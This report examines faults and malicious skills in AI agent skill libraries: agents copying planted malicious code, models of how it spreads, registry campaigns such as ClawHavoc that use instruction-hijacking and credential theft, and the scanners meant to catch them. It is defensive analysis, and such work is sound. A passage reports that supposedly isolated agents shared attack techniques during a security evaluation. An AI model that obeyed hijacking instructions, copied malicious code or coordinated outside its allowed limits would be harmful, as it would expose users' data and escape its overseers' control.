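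The standard deviation, which measures how far a number typically strays from its average, shows the difference. For *n* deployments, a fault probability *p* and a correlation *r* between the faults of any two deployments, it is

√( *n* · *p* · (1 − *p*) · (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*) )

The standard deviation is about 3 with independent faults (*r* = 0) and about 99 with one shared skill (*r* = 1). Many real cases lie in between, because a shared fault may affect only some users. For example, the decimal comma step in monthly-report has no effect in a shop that never uses commas in its figures. But even a correlation of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 32.

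A thousand faulty deployments at once often do more than a hundred times the harm of ten. A support team, for example, may be able to correct ten wrong sales reports in a day but not a thousand. If the harm from each faulty deployment just adds up, sharing makes no difference on average. But sharing also makes careful review more practical, because one review of a shared skill protects everyone who uses it, and nobody would review 1,000 separate procedures that carefully. If the review halves the chance of a fault, the expected number of faulty deployments drops from ten to five.

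*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the top 10% of skills in OpenClaw's public registry received 46.93% of all downloads. Downloads are not the same as active use, but a fault in one of these skills could reach far more deployments than a fault in a typical one.

### Different agents, same mistakes

Engineers have long tried to avoid shared faults by having several teams write the same program independently and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers worked separately from one specification, but their programs failed on the same inputs more often than independent faults would explain.

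*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with 69 combinations of host, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas independent faults would be expected to cause about 115 such failures. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

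Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But the groups that did fail must have failed on about 416 inputs on average, more than the average single program. A vote among three programs corrects a mistake that only one of them makes, but if two make the same mistake, they outvote the third. A shared skill resembles the specification in this experiment, so running it on three different models corrects a mistake in its text only if at least two of them avoid that mistake.

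Agents that run on the same model have even less independence. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of such agents had a correlation of 0.679. The number of independent forecasters that *N* equally correlated ones are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) · *r*)

so ten of these agents are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4. Ten agents trading in a simulated prediction market got 67.6% of the questions right, which is no better than the 70.2% a single agent managed alone.

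Using models from different companies may help less than expected. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that such models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models that found roughly 60% agreement on wrong answers. Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence that a skill is correct, especially if they have all read the same skill.

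### Copies under other names

Deleting a shared skill removes its fault only if nobody has reused the faulty part elsewhere. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 137,470 public skills and found at least one near-copy for 66.8% of them. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. Only 14.6% of the skills were exact duplicates, so a search for identical files would miss most of the near-copies. But similarity does not prove copying, since two people can write similar skills independently.

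Zhu and colleagues also searched for six kinds of risky code, such as passwords written directly into a program. They found 938 skills with at least one kind, though some were tools for legitimate security testing. Of the 16,587 links between these skills and similar ones, 16% led to a skill with the same kind of risky code. One skill for security testers had 22 near-copies, eight of which contained that kind of code. A moderator who removed only the original would leave those eight online, but removing all the near-copies too would delete 14 skills without the code.

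### Agents that copy what they read

People probably made many of these copies, but agents also copy mistakes from old skills into new ones. For example, an agent might copy monthly-report's faulty decimal comma step into a skill for quarterly reports. The new skill has its own name and may not mention monthly-report, so deleting monthly-report does not fix the mistake in the quarterly reports.

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether malicious code can spread like this. The skills in the study are programs that coding agents write and store for themselves, not SKILL.md folders, so the rates may differ for skills made mostly of written instructions.

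The researchers added eight malicious skills to a library of 232 harmless ones and gave six models 153 real software problems each. For each problem, the agent saw the code of the five skills whose descriptions matched best, then wrote and saved a new skill. It could read the retrieved skills but not run them, so any harm had to come from code it had written itself. They ran everything in a sandbox with fake passwords.

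The agents copied the malicious part into a new skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks, depending on the model, which added 31 to 64 malicious skills to the eight planted ones. The search returned a planted skill in 78.4% of the tasks with every model, so the models differed only in how often they copied the malicious part from a returned skill, which ranged from 25.9% to 53.3%. Larger models were not safer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by far the largest of the six, had the highest rate.

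The researchers designed the planted skills to encourage copying, so ordinary mistakes probably spread less easily. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied the malicious code in 11.1% of tasks after the researchers removed everything meant to encourage copying. They had also selected tasks for which an agent would plausibly want such tools. With the full attack, DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the code in 41.8% of the selected tasks and 18.7% of the benchmark's other 347 tasks.

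### A branching model

Whether the copies keep spreading depends on what happens when agents retrieve them in turn. Wu and colleagues describe this with a branching process, a type of model that epidemiologists use to work out whether an infection will grow or die out. On average, each faulty skill leads to

*ρ* = *c* · *q* · *φ*

faulty skills in the next round. Here *c* is the chance that an agent copies the fault when it retrieves the skill, *q* is the expected number of times agents retrieve the skill per round, and *φ* is the share of new copies that persist in the library. This *ρ* has nothing to do with the probability ratio in Skill-Pro's gate.

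Suppose agents retrieve a faulty skill three times per round, copy the fault 60% of the time, and 80% of the copies persist. Then *ρ* is 0.6 × 3 × 0.8 = 1.44. If agents retrieve it only half as often, *ρ* is 0.72. Starting with ten faulty skills, the expected numbers are:

| Round | *ρ* = 1.44 | *ρ* = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 21 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 4 |
| 4 | 43 | 3 |
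| 5 | 62 | 2 |

With the higher value, the number of faulty skills grows about sixfold in five rounds. With the lower value, the fault eventually dies out, and the chance that any of the ten lines of copies survives for 20 rounds is at most 1.4%.

These are averages, and chance matters a lot while there are few copies. If the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, a single faulty skill with a *ρ* of 1.44 has a 46% chance of dying out by itself. The chance that ten separate faulty skills all die out is less than one in a thousand. Removing a fault early is therefore much easier than removing it after a few rounds.

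The formula counts only new copies, but a real library also keeps some of its old skills, so predicting whether a fault will die out requires counting both. If half of the faulty skills stayed in the library each round, the growth factor in the second case would be 0.72 + 0.5 = 1.22, and the fault would spread.

### What happened after the planted skills were gone

Wu and colleagues let the agents work through the 153 tasks once and then removed the planted skills. Five more rounds followed. Between rounds, the researchers replaced half of the remaining library, chosen at random, with skills that the agent had just written. To obtain a prediction for each model, they measured *c*, *q* and *φ* using data from this experiment:

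| Model | *c* | *q* | *φ* | Predicted *ρ* | Observed growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.44 | 18.3 | 0.91 | 7.33 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.32 | 18.5 | 0.76 | 4.44 | 1.04 |
| Devstral | 0.52 | 16.7 | 0.76 | 6.55 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.20 | 6.5 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.31 | 5.9 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.45 | 12.3 | 1.00 | 5.51 | 0.46 |

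The last column gives the average change in the share of tasks in which the agent copied the malicious part.

Wu and colleagues conclude that three of the six models stayed infected. The clearest case is Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose copying rate rose from 34.6% to 68% after the planted skills were removed. The rate was nearly the same (66.7%) in a separate run where those skills stayed in the library. Removing them made little difference because the agent's own copies were enough to keep the infection going. Gemma 4 rose by about five percentage points to 29.4%, but that is only about seven more tasks and could be chance. Devstral stayed roughly level. GPT-OSS took five rounds to fall to half its original rate, so it was still producing copies too. Only MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had almost stopped producing them.

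The model predicted growth for all six, but only two grew, and its values were 1.5 to 12 times too high. Some overestimation was inevitable because the library had a fixed size and the copying rate cannot exceed 100%, so sevenfold growth could not have lasted even two rounds. The researchers had also measured *q* with each copy alone in the original library, whereas in the experiment many copies competed with one another and with other new skills for the same five places.

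The formula was most misleading for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model copied the faulty skill readily, and each copy was easy to retrieve when tested alone, so the predicted *ρ* was 5.51. But the agent retrieved no infected copies in the 765 tasks after the removal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to write skills for one task, and other skills in the changing library ranked above them, keeping them out of the top five. The researchers have not established which skills these were. Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 wrote more general skills, which kept matching unrelated tasks.

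If *q* is set to its real value of zero, the formula correctly predicts that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copies die out. But *q* depends on everything else in the library and changes whenever the other skills do. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which applies an epidemic model to agents more broadly, likewise treats the reproduction number as something to estimate for each deployment. General skills spread best, which is also worrying because a shared library is supposed to contain skills that suit many tasks.

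Agents' mistakes also have more opportunities to spread when a library fills up quickly with the agents' own work. With the planted skills still available, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copying rate fell back to its starting level when a quarter of the library changed each round. The rate reached about 53% when half changed, and it reached 60.1% and was still rising when three quarters changed.

### An instruction against copying

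Wu and colleagues reduced *c* by adding four lines to the system prompt, warning the agent that retrieved skills may be compromised and telling it to write only the code its task needs. With this instruction, no model copied the malicious part in more than 1.8% of the tasks, and none of the copied code ran. The rate also stayed at or below 2.6% with other kinds of malicious code and after five rounds of copying, except in one set of 15 tasks, where one model copied the code once (6.7%).

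The wording of the instruction can vary, but it has to be specific. Two versions that advised only general caution left DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copying rate at 30.1% and 31.4%, not far below the 41.8% without any warning. The specific instruction also worked against several attacks revised to get around it. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows the instruction's exact text and optimises against it.

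The instruction seems to have only minor drawbacks. No model completed significantly fewer tasks with it, but a task counted as completed if the agent submitted any solution within 15 steps, even an incorrect one. Agents also reused harmless code less often. In a library without malicious skills, DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied certain harmless parts of retrieved skills in 13.7% of tasks without the instruction and 2.0% with it, which could be a loss in a library meant for reuse.

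An instruction to write only what the task needs probably would not stop an honest mistake. The agent can recognise the planted material as suspicious and irrelevant to its task, but the decimal comma step in monthly-report looks like a necessary part of preparing the figures, so the agent would probably keep it.

### A library with a quarantine

The other remedy reduces *q* to zero for everything agents write. It splits the library into two parts. Agents can retrieve skills only from the part where a trusted curator has signed every entry, and the new skills they write go into the other part, which is a quarantine. Even if an agent copies a fault, no later task can retrieve the copy.

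Wu and colleagues did not test this remedy in an experiment. They prove mathematically that it stops copies from spreading, provided that:

- agents cannot forge a signature or get the curator to sign their skills;
- no skill leaves quarantine;
- agents cannot see quarantined skills in any other way, for example through error messages or memory.

The second condition is expensive. If no skill ever leaves quarantine, agents can no longer learn from each other's new skills, which defeats the purpose of skill evolution. In practice, a curator would review skills and release the good ones. If the curator wrongly releases a share *e* of the faulty copies, the growth factor becomes

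*ρ* = *c* · *q* · *φ* · *e*

In the earlier example with a *ρ* of 1.44, the curator can stop the spread by catching slightly more than 31% of the copies, because *e* then drops below 1/1.44. With the value of 7.33 predicted for Qwen3-Coder-Next, the curator would have to catch more than 86%. An imperfect review could therefore stop the spread if its mistakes are independent, but they may well not be. All the copies contain the same fault, and a curator who overlooks it once is likely to overlook it again.

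Quarantine also cannot prevent the first harm. A signature shows only that the curator approved a skill, so agents can still retrieve a malicious skill that has been signed and copy its code. An agent may also run code it has just written before saving it. In one test, a filter rejected every infected skill when agents tried to save it, so none entered the library, but the malicious code had already run in 49 of the 153 tasks.

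Finally, the guarantee covers only what passes through the library. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports simulations in which malicious instructions spread between separate assistants through ordinary documents their users exchanged. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also passed procedures to one another outside any skill library when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 7% of the agents in the dataset used techniques that others had packaged and posted there.

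## Malicious skills found in public registries

Attackers had published hundreds of malicious skills on public registries by early February 2026. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the researchers planted the malicious skills themselves.

### ClawHavoc

Most of these malicious skills appeared on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports a first wave of 28 skills on 27–29 January and a much larger wave from 31 January to 2 February. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from an OpenClaw agent, and Koi then named the campaign ClawHavoc. Koi (2026) reports that 341 of the skills were malicious and that 335 of these used nearly identical methods.

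The 335 skills were disguised as useful tools and led users or their agents to install malware. By Koi's count, 111 were presented as tools for cryptocurrency wallets, 57 for YouTube videos, and 51 for finance or social media. Others imitated ClawHub's software under slightly misspelled names or were presented as tools for keeping the user's programs up to date. Just under half of the skills targeted people who trade cryptocurrencies or bet on prediction markets. These figures are approximate, because Koi's categories add up to 345 skills rather than 335.

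Koi identified the Mac malware as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, documents, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows version records what the user types. People often connect OpenClaw to their email, calendar and messaging accounts, so stolen access keys could expose those too. Neither Koi nor OpenSourceMalware documents an actual theft, so the losses are unknown.

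Koi counts the other six malicious skills separately. Three fetched malware from the same server as ClawHavoc, so the same attackers probably made them. Two gave an attacker control of the user's computer, and one that claimed to report the weather sent out the agent's stored credentials.

The registry was slow to react. OpenSourceMalware writes that it contacted the administrators and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, several times. In early February, most of the malicious skills were still in the project's public code repository. Steinberger then added a way for users to report skills. According to The Hacker News (2026), ClawHub hid a skill once more than three users had reported it, and each user could have up to 20 open reports. Hiding all 341 malicious skills at once would therefore have taken four reports each, or 1,364 reports from at least 69 users.

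OpenClaw soon announced that VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, would scan every skill published on ClawHub, a change that Underhill (2026) reported on 9 February in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*. A week later, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the registry had fallen from 11.9% to at most 7.7%. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* gives a higher total of at least 1,184 and says that 3,498 skills remained on the platform after a large-scale removal. The 1,184 include skills that ClawHub no longer listed, so these two figures can't be used to calculate the share that was malicious.

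### How common malicious skills are

Several other teams audited public skills at about the same time and got very different results. Snyk (2026), another security company, scanned 3,984 skills, mostly or entirely from ClawHub. Its scanner combined fixed rules with language models, and people then checked the flagged skills.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, used a much larger sample of 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two directories that list skills hosted on GitHub. They narrowed it down in three steps:

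1. A search for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords, left 4,287 candidates.
2. The team ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded what it did. This left 762 with at least one warning sign.
3. Two researchers reviewed these independently and confirmed 157 as malicious.

Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier scan that checked 31,132 skills for security weaknesses but did not test whether anyone had put them there on purpose.

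| Audit | Date | Registry | Skills | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier scan | By January 2026 | Two marketplaces | 31,132 | Skills with a security weakness | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 98,380 | Skills confirmed as malicious after running them | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koi | Early February 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
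| Snyk | Early February 2026 | Mainly ClawHub | 3,984 | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Snyk | Early February 2026 | Mainly ClawHub | 3,984 | Skills with a critical flaw | 534 (13.4%) |

The 26.1% and 13.4% are shares of skills with flaws, and many flaws are honest mistakes or result from what the skill is meant to do. Suspicious patterns are also weak evidence of malicious intent. In the earlier scan, 5.2% of skills contained patterns that the researchers considered strong signs of malice. But when Liu and colleagues tested their own suspicious candidates, they could confirm malice in only 3.7% of them.

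Much of the gap between Liu's 0.16% and Koi's 11.9% comes from which registries they examined and when. Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January from registries other than ClawHub, and most of the ClawHavoc campaign's skills appeared on ClawHub at the very end of that month. Without the campaign's 335 skills, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. The 11.9% therefore mainly reflects how many near-identical skills one group uploaded within a few days, and is a poor guide to the risk of a typical skill.

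Koi's share is six times as high as Snyk's, probably because Snyk's 76 are only the cases its staff had confirmed by hand. Many of Koi's 341 skills could be among the 534 in which Snyk's scanner found a critical flaw. Date and registry can't explain the gap, because the two companies audited the same registry only days apart. Snyk's sample included skills that ClawHub had hosted at any time up to 3 February, so it should have contained most of ClawHavoc. Snyk's researchers write that 76 is an undercount, so 1.9% is best read as a minimum.

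The 0.16% is a minimum too. Liu and colleagues reviewed a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks their tests had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates would include about 80 more malicious skills, raising the share to 0.24%. Most of the sampled candidates contained triggers that did not go off during the 60-second test, so some of those may also have been malicious. Even if every candidate were malicious, the share would be only 4.4%, not counting any malicious skills that matched none of the patterns.

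The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them. The team treats the removals as independent confirmation that it classified the skills correctly, but they are weaker evidence than that, because a registry has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported as malware.

### The 1,467 "malicious" skills

Some accounts of the Snyk audit say it found 1,467 malicious skills. The error probably comes from Snyk's own post, which has "1467 Malicious Payloads" in its headline. According to the body of the post, 1,467 skills had at least one security flaw of any severity, and 76 had a confirmed malicious payload.

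A skill could be among the 1,467 without doing anything wrong. Snyk's scanner flagged 17.7% of ClawHub skills because they read outside material, such as web pages, which might contain a prompt injection. It flagged 8.7% because they had direct access to money, as any payment skill must. Both are reasons for caution, but neither suggests that the author meant harm.

Snyk's researchers later published a more careful account, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the figures of 76 and 534 but drops the misleading headline. It also reports that 0.7% of ClawHub skills had passwords or keys in their text, whereas the original post said 10.9%. The post gave the same 10.9% for suspicious downloads, so somebody may have copied the number into the wrong row. Koi and Snyk both sell security products and promoted their own scanners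 alongside these results, which is another reason to check what a headline figure counts.

### Data thieves and agent hijackers

Liu and colleagues distinguish two types of attack. What they call Data Thieves download and run outside code, usually to collect passwords and access keys and send them away. Agent Hijackers instead contain instructions that override those of the user or the agent's developer, so that the agent acts for the attacker. The 157 skills divide as follows:

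| | Overrides instructions | Does not override instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs outside code | 8 | 110 (Data Thieves) |
| Does not run outside code | 16 (Agent Hijackers) | 23 |

If the two techniques were independent, about 18 skills would use both, but only 8 do. The odds ratio measures this tendency:

(8 × 23) / (110 × 16) ≈ 0.10

A value of 1 would mean the techniques are unrelated, and a value below 1 means that skills with one are less likely to have the other. Liu and colleagues report 0.11 and conclude that attackers follow two distinct strategies.

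This conclusion is doubtful, because one actor made 54.1% of the malicious skills, or about 85, from templates that imitate well-known brands. Skills from one template are not independent evidence. If all 85 are Data Thieves, as the paper's account suggests, then 8 of the other 72 skills use both techniques, when 11 would be expected if the techniques were independent. A gap that small could easily be chance. The two types still usefully describe what malicious skills do, but the data are weak evidence that separate groups of attackers specialise in them.

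Skills that hijack the agent are rare only under Liu and colleagues' narrow definition, which counts only attempts to override other instructions. Liu and colleagues also found 119 instances of subtler wording that steers the agent, for example to keep it from warning the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted any hidden or deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, and found it in 91% of their 76 malicious skills, always together with malicious code.

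Of the 632 harmful elements in Liu's malicious skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in program code, so a scanner that checks only code would miss most of them. A skill's name doesn't reliably reveal the harm either. One of the calculator skills gave an outsider control of the computer, and an email skill secretly sent the skill's author a copy of every message.

A few authors also published most of the malicious skills in the other data. OpenSourceMalware traced 354 of 386 skills (92%) to a single ClawHub account, which published 28 versions of one supposed updating tool. Snyk found an account with more than 40 skills that all followed the same pattern. Banning one account can therefore stop much of a campaign, at least until the attacker opens another.

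### The June cases

Scanning did not keep all malicious skills off ClawHub. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the registry between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Fadilpašić reported the findings on 25 June 2026 in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

Two of the five closely resembled ClawHavoc. They appeared on 17 May as assistants for users of TradingView, a service for traders, and directed them to malware that steals data from Macs. A third installed ClawHavoc's malware from the original server, which was still in use more than three months after Koi's report. The software company JFrog had publicly reported this skill in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May.

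The other two made money without stealing files or passwords. One offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, and it always had to recommend these products through links that paid the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the advice after installation by editing the list. The user would get a plausible answer and have little reason to be suspicious.

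The last skill told agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in a wallet controlled by the skill's operator. Once enough agents had joined, the operator could buy a new digital token at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents. Outside buyers might then mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls the scheme fraud. Neither skill needs malware, so scanning for known malware would not be enough to find others like them.

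OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The five cases prove that harmful skills got past the scanners, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens because Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined.

### Copies that turned harmful later

A skill can also be harmless when users first install it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes such a case on skills.sh, the registry run by the company Vercel. The attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a very similar name:

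- **2 July:** The attacker set up a lookalike organisation on GitHub and copied Paperclip's entire code repository.
- **5 July:** The copied skills appeared on skills.sh, and their text was still identical to the originals.
- **11 July:** The attacker added setup instructions that led agents to run a program for stealing credentials. That day, the skills reached eighth place on the registry's list of trending skills.
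- **2 August:** Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

The program searched for passwords and access keys in more than 100 places, including where developers keep credentials for cloud services and databases. Each skill's main file, SKILL.md, still described legitimate tasks. The harmful instructions were in a separate document that agents opened only when they had to install or start Paperclip, so someone who read only SKILL.md would not have found them.

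The harmful skills stayed online for 22 days. The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Researchers spotted one in less than two hours and the other in less than an hour. This comparison covers only one attacker, but it suggests that the people and programs watching for malware noticed it much faster in ordinary software than in skills.

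Snyk's February audit had found no critical flaws in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, and its researchers suggested that community curation and popularity help better skills rise to the top. The Paperclip copies are a counterexample because they gained users while clean and kept their place in the registry after the attacker changed them.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, along with hundreds of empty package names that attackers seemed to be reserving for later. Removing a skill from the registry does not remove it from users' computers, so anyone who had installed one of the copies had to delete it themselves.

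### Downloads are not victims

By August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations of the Paperclip copies. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, a report on Zenity's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, points out that this is the number of downloads, not of victims.

The number of people involved could be far smaller than the 1.7 million installations. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installations and six skills together had 46,600, so all six had almost the same number. That would happen if most users installed the whole set, and the total would then count each user six times. If the pattern held until August, 1.7 million would mean about 280,000 installations of the set. One person can also install the set several times, and automated systems may install it too. Some installations date from before 11 July,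 when the skills were still clean.

A harmful version could harm a user only if the agent followed the harmful setup instructions or ran the altered software, and many users who installed one may never have asked the agent to do anything that required either. The ClawHub account with 354 malicious skills had almost 7,000 downloads, or about 20 per skill, but OpenSourceMalware does not say how many led to an infection.

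Attackers can also inflate download counts, which can attract real users. In *Hijacking trust*, the security company Silverfort describes a test that exploited a weakness in ClawHub to rank its own skill first by downloads in its category. Over the next six days, agents in more than 50 cities ran the skill 3,900 times. Silverfort reported the weakness on 16 March 2026, and ClawHub has since addressed it.

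Download counts can also be too low because they leave out copies that users get elsewhere. Most ClawHavoc skills remained in OpenClaw's public code repository for a time, and Zenity warns that other repositories and directories may still contain the harmful Paperclip instructions. Zenity does not know how many people lost data.

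## Checking a skill before it is admitted

At first, ClawHub published skills without checking them and removed bad ones after somebody complained. An admission check keeps a skill out of the library until it passes. There are four main kinds of check, and each can find problems that the others miss.

### Four kinds of check

Suppose someone changes totals.py in a copy of monthly-report and uploads the copy to a registry. The script still adds up the sales, but it also sends the order export to an outside website.

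Pattern and code scanning uses the fewest resources of any check. A program compares the files with known malware and searches the code for risky operations, such as reading passwords or sending data. This takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time. Here, the scanner would find that totals.py reads a file and contacts a website, but a harmless skill that sends the report to the company's own accounting service would do the same. If the request to send the export were written as a sentence in SKILL.md instead of as code, the scanner might miss it, because people can word the same request in countless ways.

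A language model can read the whole folder and compare what the skill does with what it claims to do. The description of monthly-report doesn't mention an upload, so an upload is suspicious whether it is in the script or in the text. SafeEvolve's critic does a similar check on skills that agents write themselves. But the reviewing model has to judge whether an unexpected step is malicious, and different models give different answers. It also can't read anything the skill downloads only at run time.

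Running a skill under observation shows what it does. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this with model-written malicious skills for *MalSkillBench*, a collection of skills for testing scanners. They gave an agent in an isolated container an ordinary request that matched the skill's description, and monitoring software recorded file accesses, network connections and running programs for up to six minutes. Malicious code left clear traces, with a median of seven recorded events that matched the planned attack. Attacks consisting only of instructions left no such traces, so the team used another model to judge the agent's answers. Checking is harder for a registry, which doesn't know in advance which files and addresses to look for. A test run also can't reveal harm that occurs only later or with another user's data.

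A human reviewer can settle questions that the other checks leave open, such as whether a website belongs to the user's own company. But people are slow, and they overlook things that a program can easily find, such as characters that don't show up on screen.

These checks are unlikely to catch an honest mistake. The decimal comma step in monthly-report sends no data out and does what the text says, so it would probably pass all four. Finding it requires tests on real tasks, like the gates Shang and colleagues used to keep unhelpful skills out of a library.

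### Comparing the text with the code

A skill's instructions and code can each look harmless but cause harm together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint presentations. Its instructions require the agent to back up the finished file, which sounds sensible. The backup script sends the file to an outside server, as a legitimate online backup would. A reviewer can spot the problem only by reading both and noticing that the skill sends the presentation to a third party when the user only wanted it edited.

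One way to look for such problems is to list what the text declares and what the code does, then compare the lists. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, write *D* for the set of capabilities in the documentation and *C* for the set in the code. Each capability is a resource together with a kind of access. For the altered monthly-report, the sets might be:

- *D* = {(order export, read)}
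- *C* = {(order export, read), (outside website, send)}

SkillProbe reports a hidden function when the code has a capability that the text doesn't mention. The text can also declare capabilities that the code lacks, or each can contain something missing from the other. If the declared capabilities (*D*) and the code's capabilities (*C*) are equal, the skill passes this comparison, but it may still be harmful. For example, a skill with a harmful upload can pass if its author openly describes the upload as a "backup".

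The team ran SkillProbe on the 2,500 most downloaded ClawHub skills in March 2026. It found nothing wrong with 9.9%, approved 59.8% with minor findings, and marked 30.4% for closer review. The paper's claim that over 90% of popular skills failed rigorous auditing counts the approved 59.8% as failures. Nobody had established which skills were malicious, so the audit gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The verdict also depends on the model doing the audit. When eight models audited the same 20 popular skills, GPT-5.2-Codex marked one for closer review and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked nine.

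SkillProbe also looks for skills that could be dangerous together, for example one that outputs passwords and another that sends data out. The paper reports 75,373 risk links among 499 skills. However, SkillProbe links any two skills that have the same type of risk, so a link doesn't show that one skill could do harm through the other.

Zhao and colleagues go further and translate the text into a kind of program. Their scanner, SCS, has a fixed list of basic operations, such as reading a file, running a command or sending data. A model turns each instruction into some of these operations, or into nothing if the instruction only concerns style. An instruction to read the order export and send it to a website would become something like this:

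```
v0 = read_file("order export")
http_post("outside website", v0)
```

The variable v0 records that the data being sent came from the export. SCS then combines these lines and the skill's actual code into one graph of where data goes. It labels data by how sensitive it is and how far its source can be trusted, and tracks what the data can be used to do. Fixed rules flag dangerous paths, such as a private file reaching an outside server.

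The translation is the weak point. Five models each translated 400 instructions from real skills, and each model got 92.5% to 94.5% of them fully correct. If 94% of instructions are translated correctly and errors are independent, a skill with ten instructions has a 54% chance of an error-free translation. Many of these errors would not affect the verdict, but leaving out the upload would.

### From VirusTotal to ClawScan

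ClawHub's first automatic check relied on VirusTotal. OpenClaw described the process in February 2026:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into an archive and computes its SHA-256 hash.
2. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed an identical archive, the result comes back immediately.
3. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the archive, and a VirusTotal service called Code Insight analyses it.
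4. ClawHub approves the skill if the result is "benign". If the result is "suspicious", the skill stays available with a warning. If it is "malicious", ClawHub blocks downloads.
5. ClawHub scans all active skills again every day.

Code Insight already did more than scan for viruses. It uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read the whole package, starting with SKILL.md (VirusTotal, 2026). The daily rescans are useful even for unchanged skills, because VirusTotal may have learned about new malware since the last scan. OpenClaw warned from the start that harmful instructions in ordinary language would not trigger a virus signature.

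By the end of May, VirusTotal was one of three scanners feeding into a wider review. The second looks for dangerous patterns in code and text. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, looks for hidden instructions, excessive capabilities and mismatches between a skill's purpose and its behaviour. According to OpenClaw, an AI agent then weighs all three results together with the skill's origin and moderation history. This step, called ClawScan, rates the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious before it appears in the registry. OpenClaw doesn't describe any routine human review at this point.

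In July, OpenClaw still described VirusTotal's results as "telemetry" that does not replace ClawScan's analysis. Findings from SkillSpector or the pattern scanner don't block a skill by themselves either. The verdict therefore depends mainly on one language model, which in May was almost always OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This lets ClawHub accept a skill that needs broad access for a good reason, but the model's mistakes affect the whole registry. Attackers have repeatedly got malicious skills past scanners, so a clean verdict doesn't prove that a skill is safe.

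The three scanners rarely flag the same skills. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared the scanners' results for 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the pattern scanner 6.6%. Only 468 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a warning from just one scanner. ClawScan labelled 25,504 skills (37.8%) suspicious but only 206 (0.3%) malicious.

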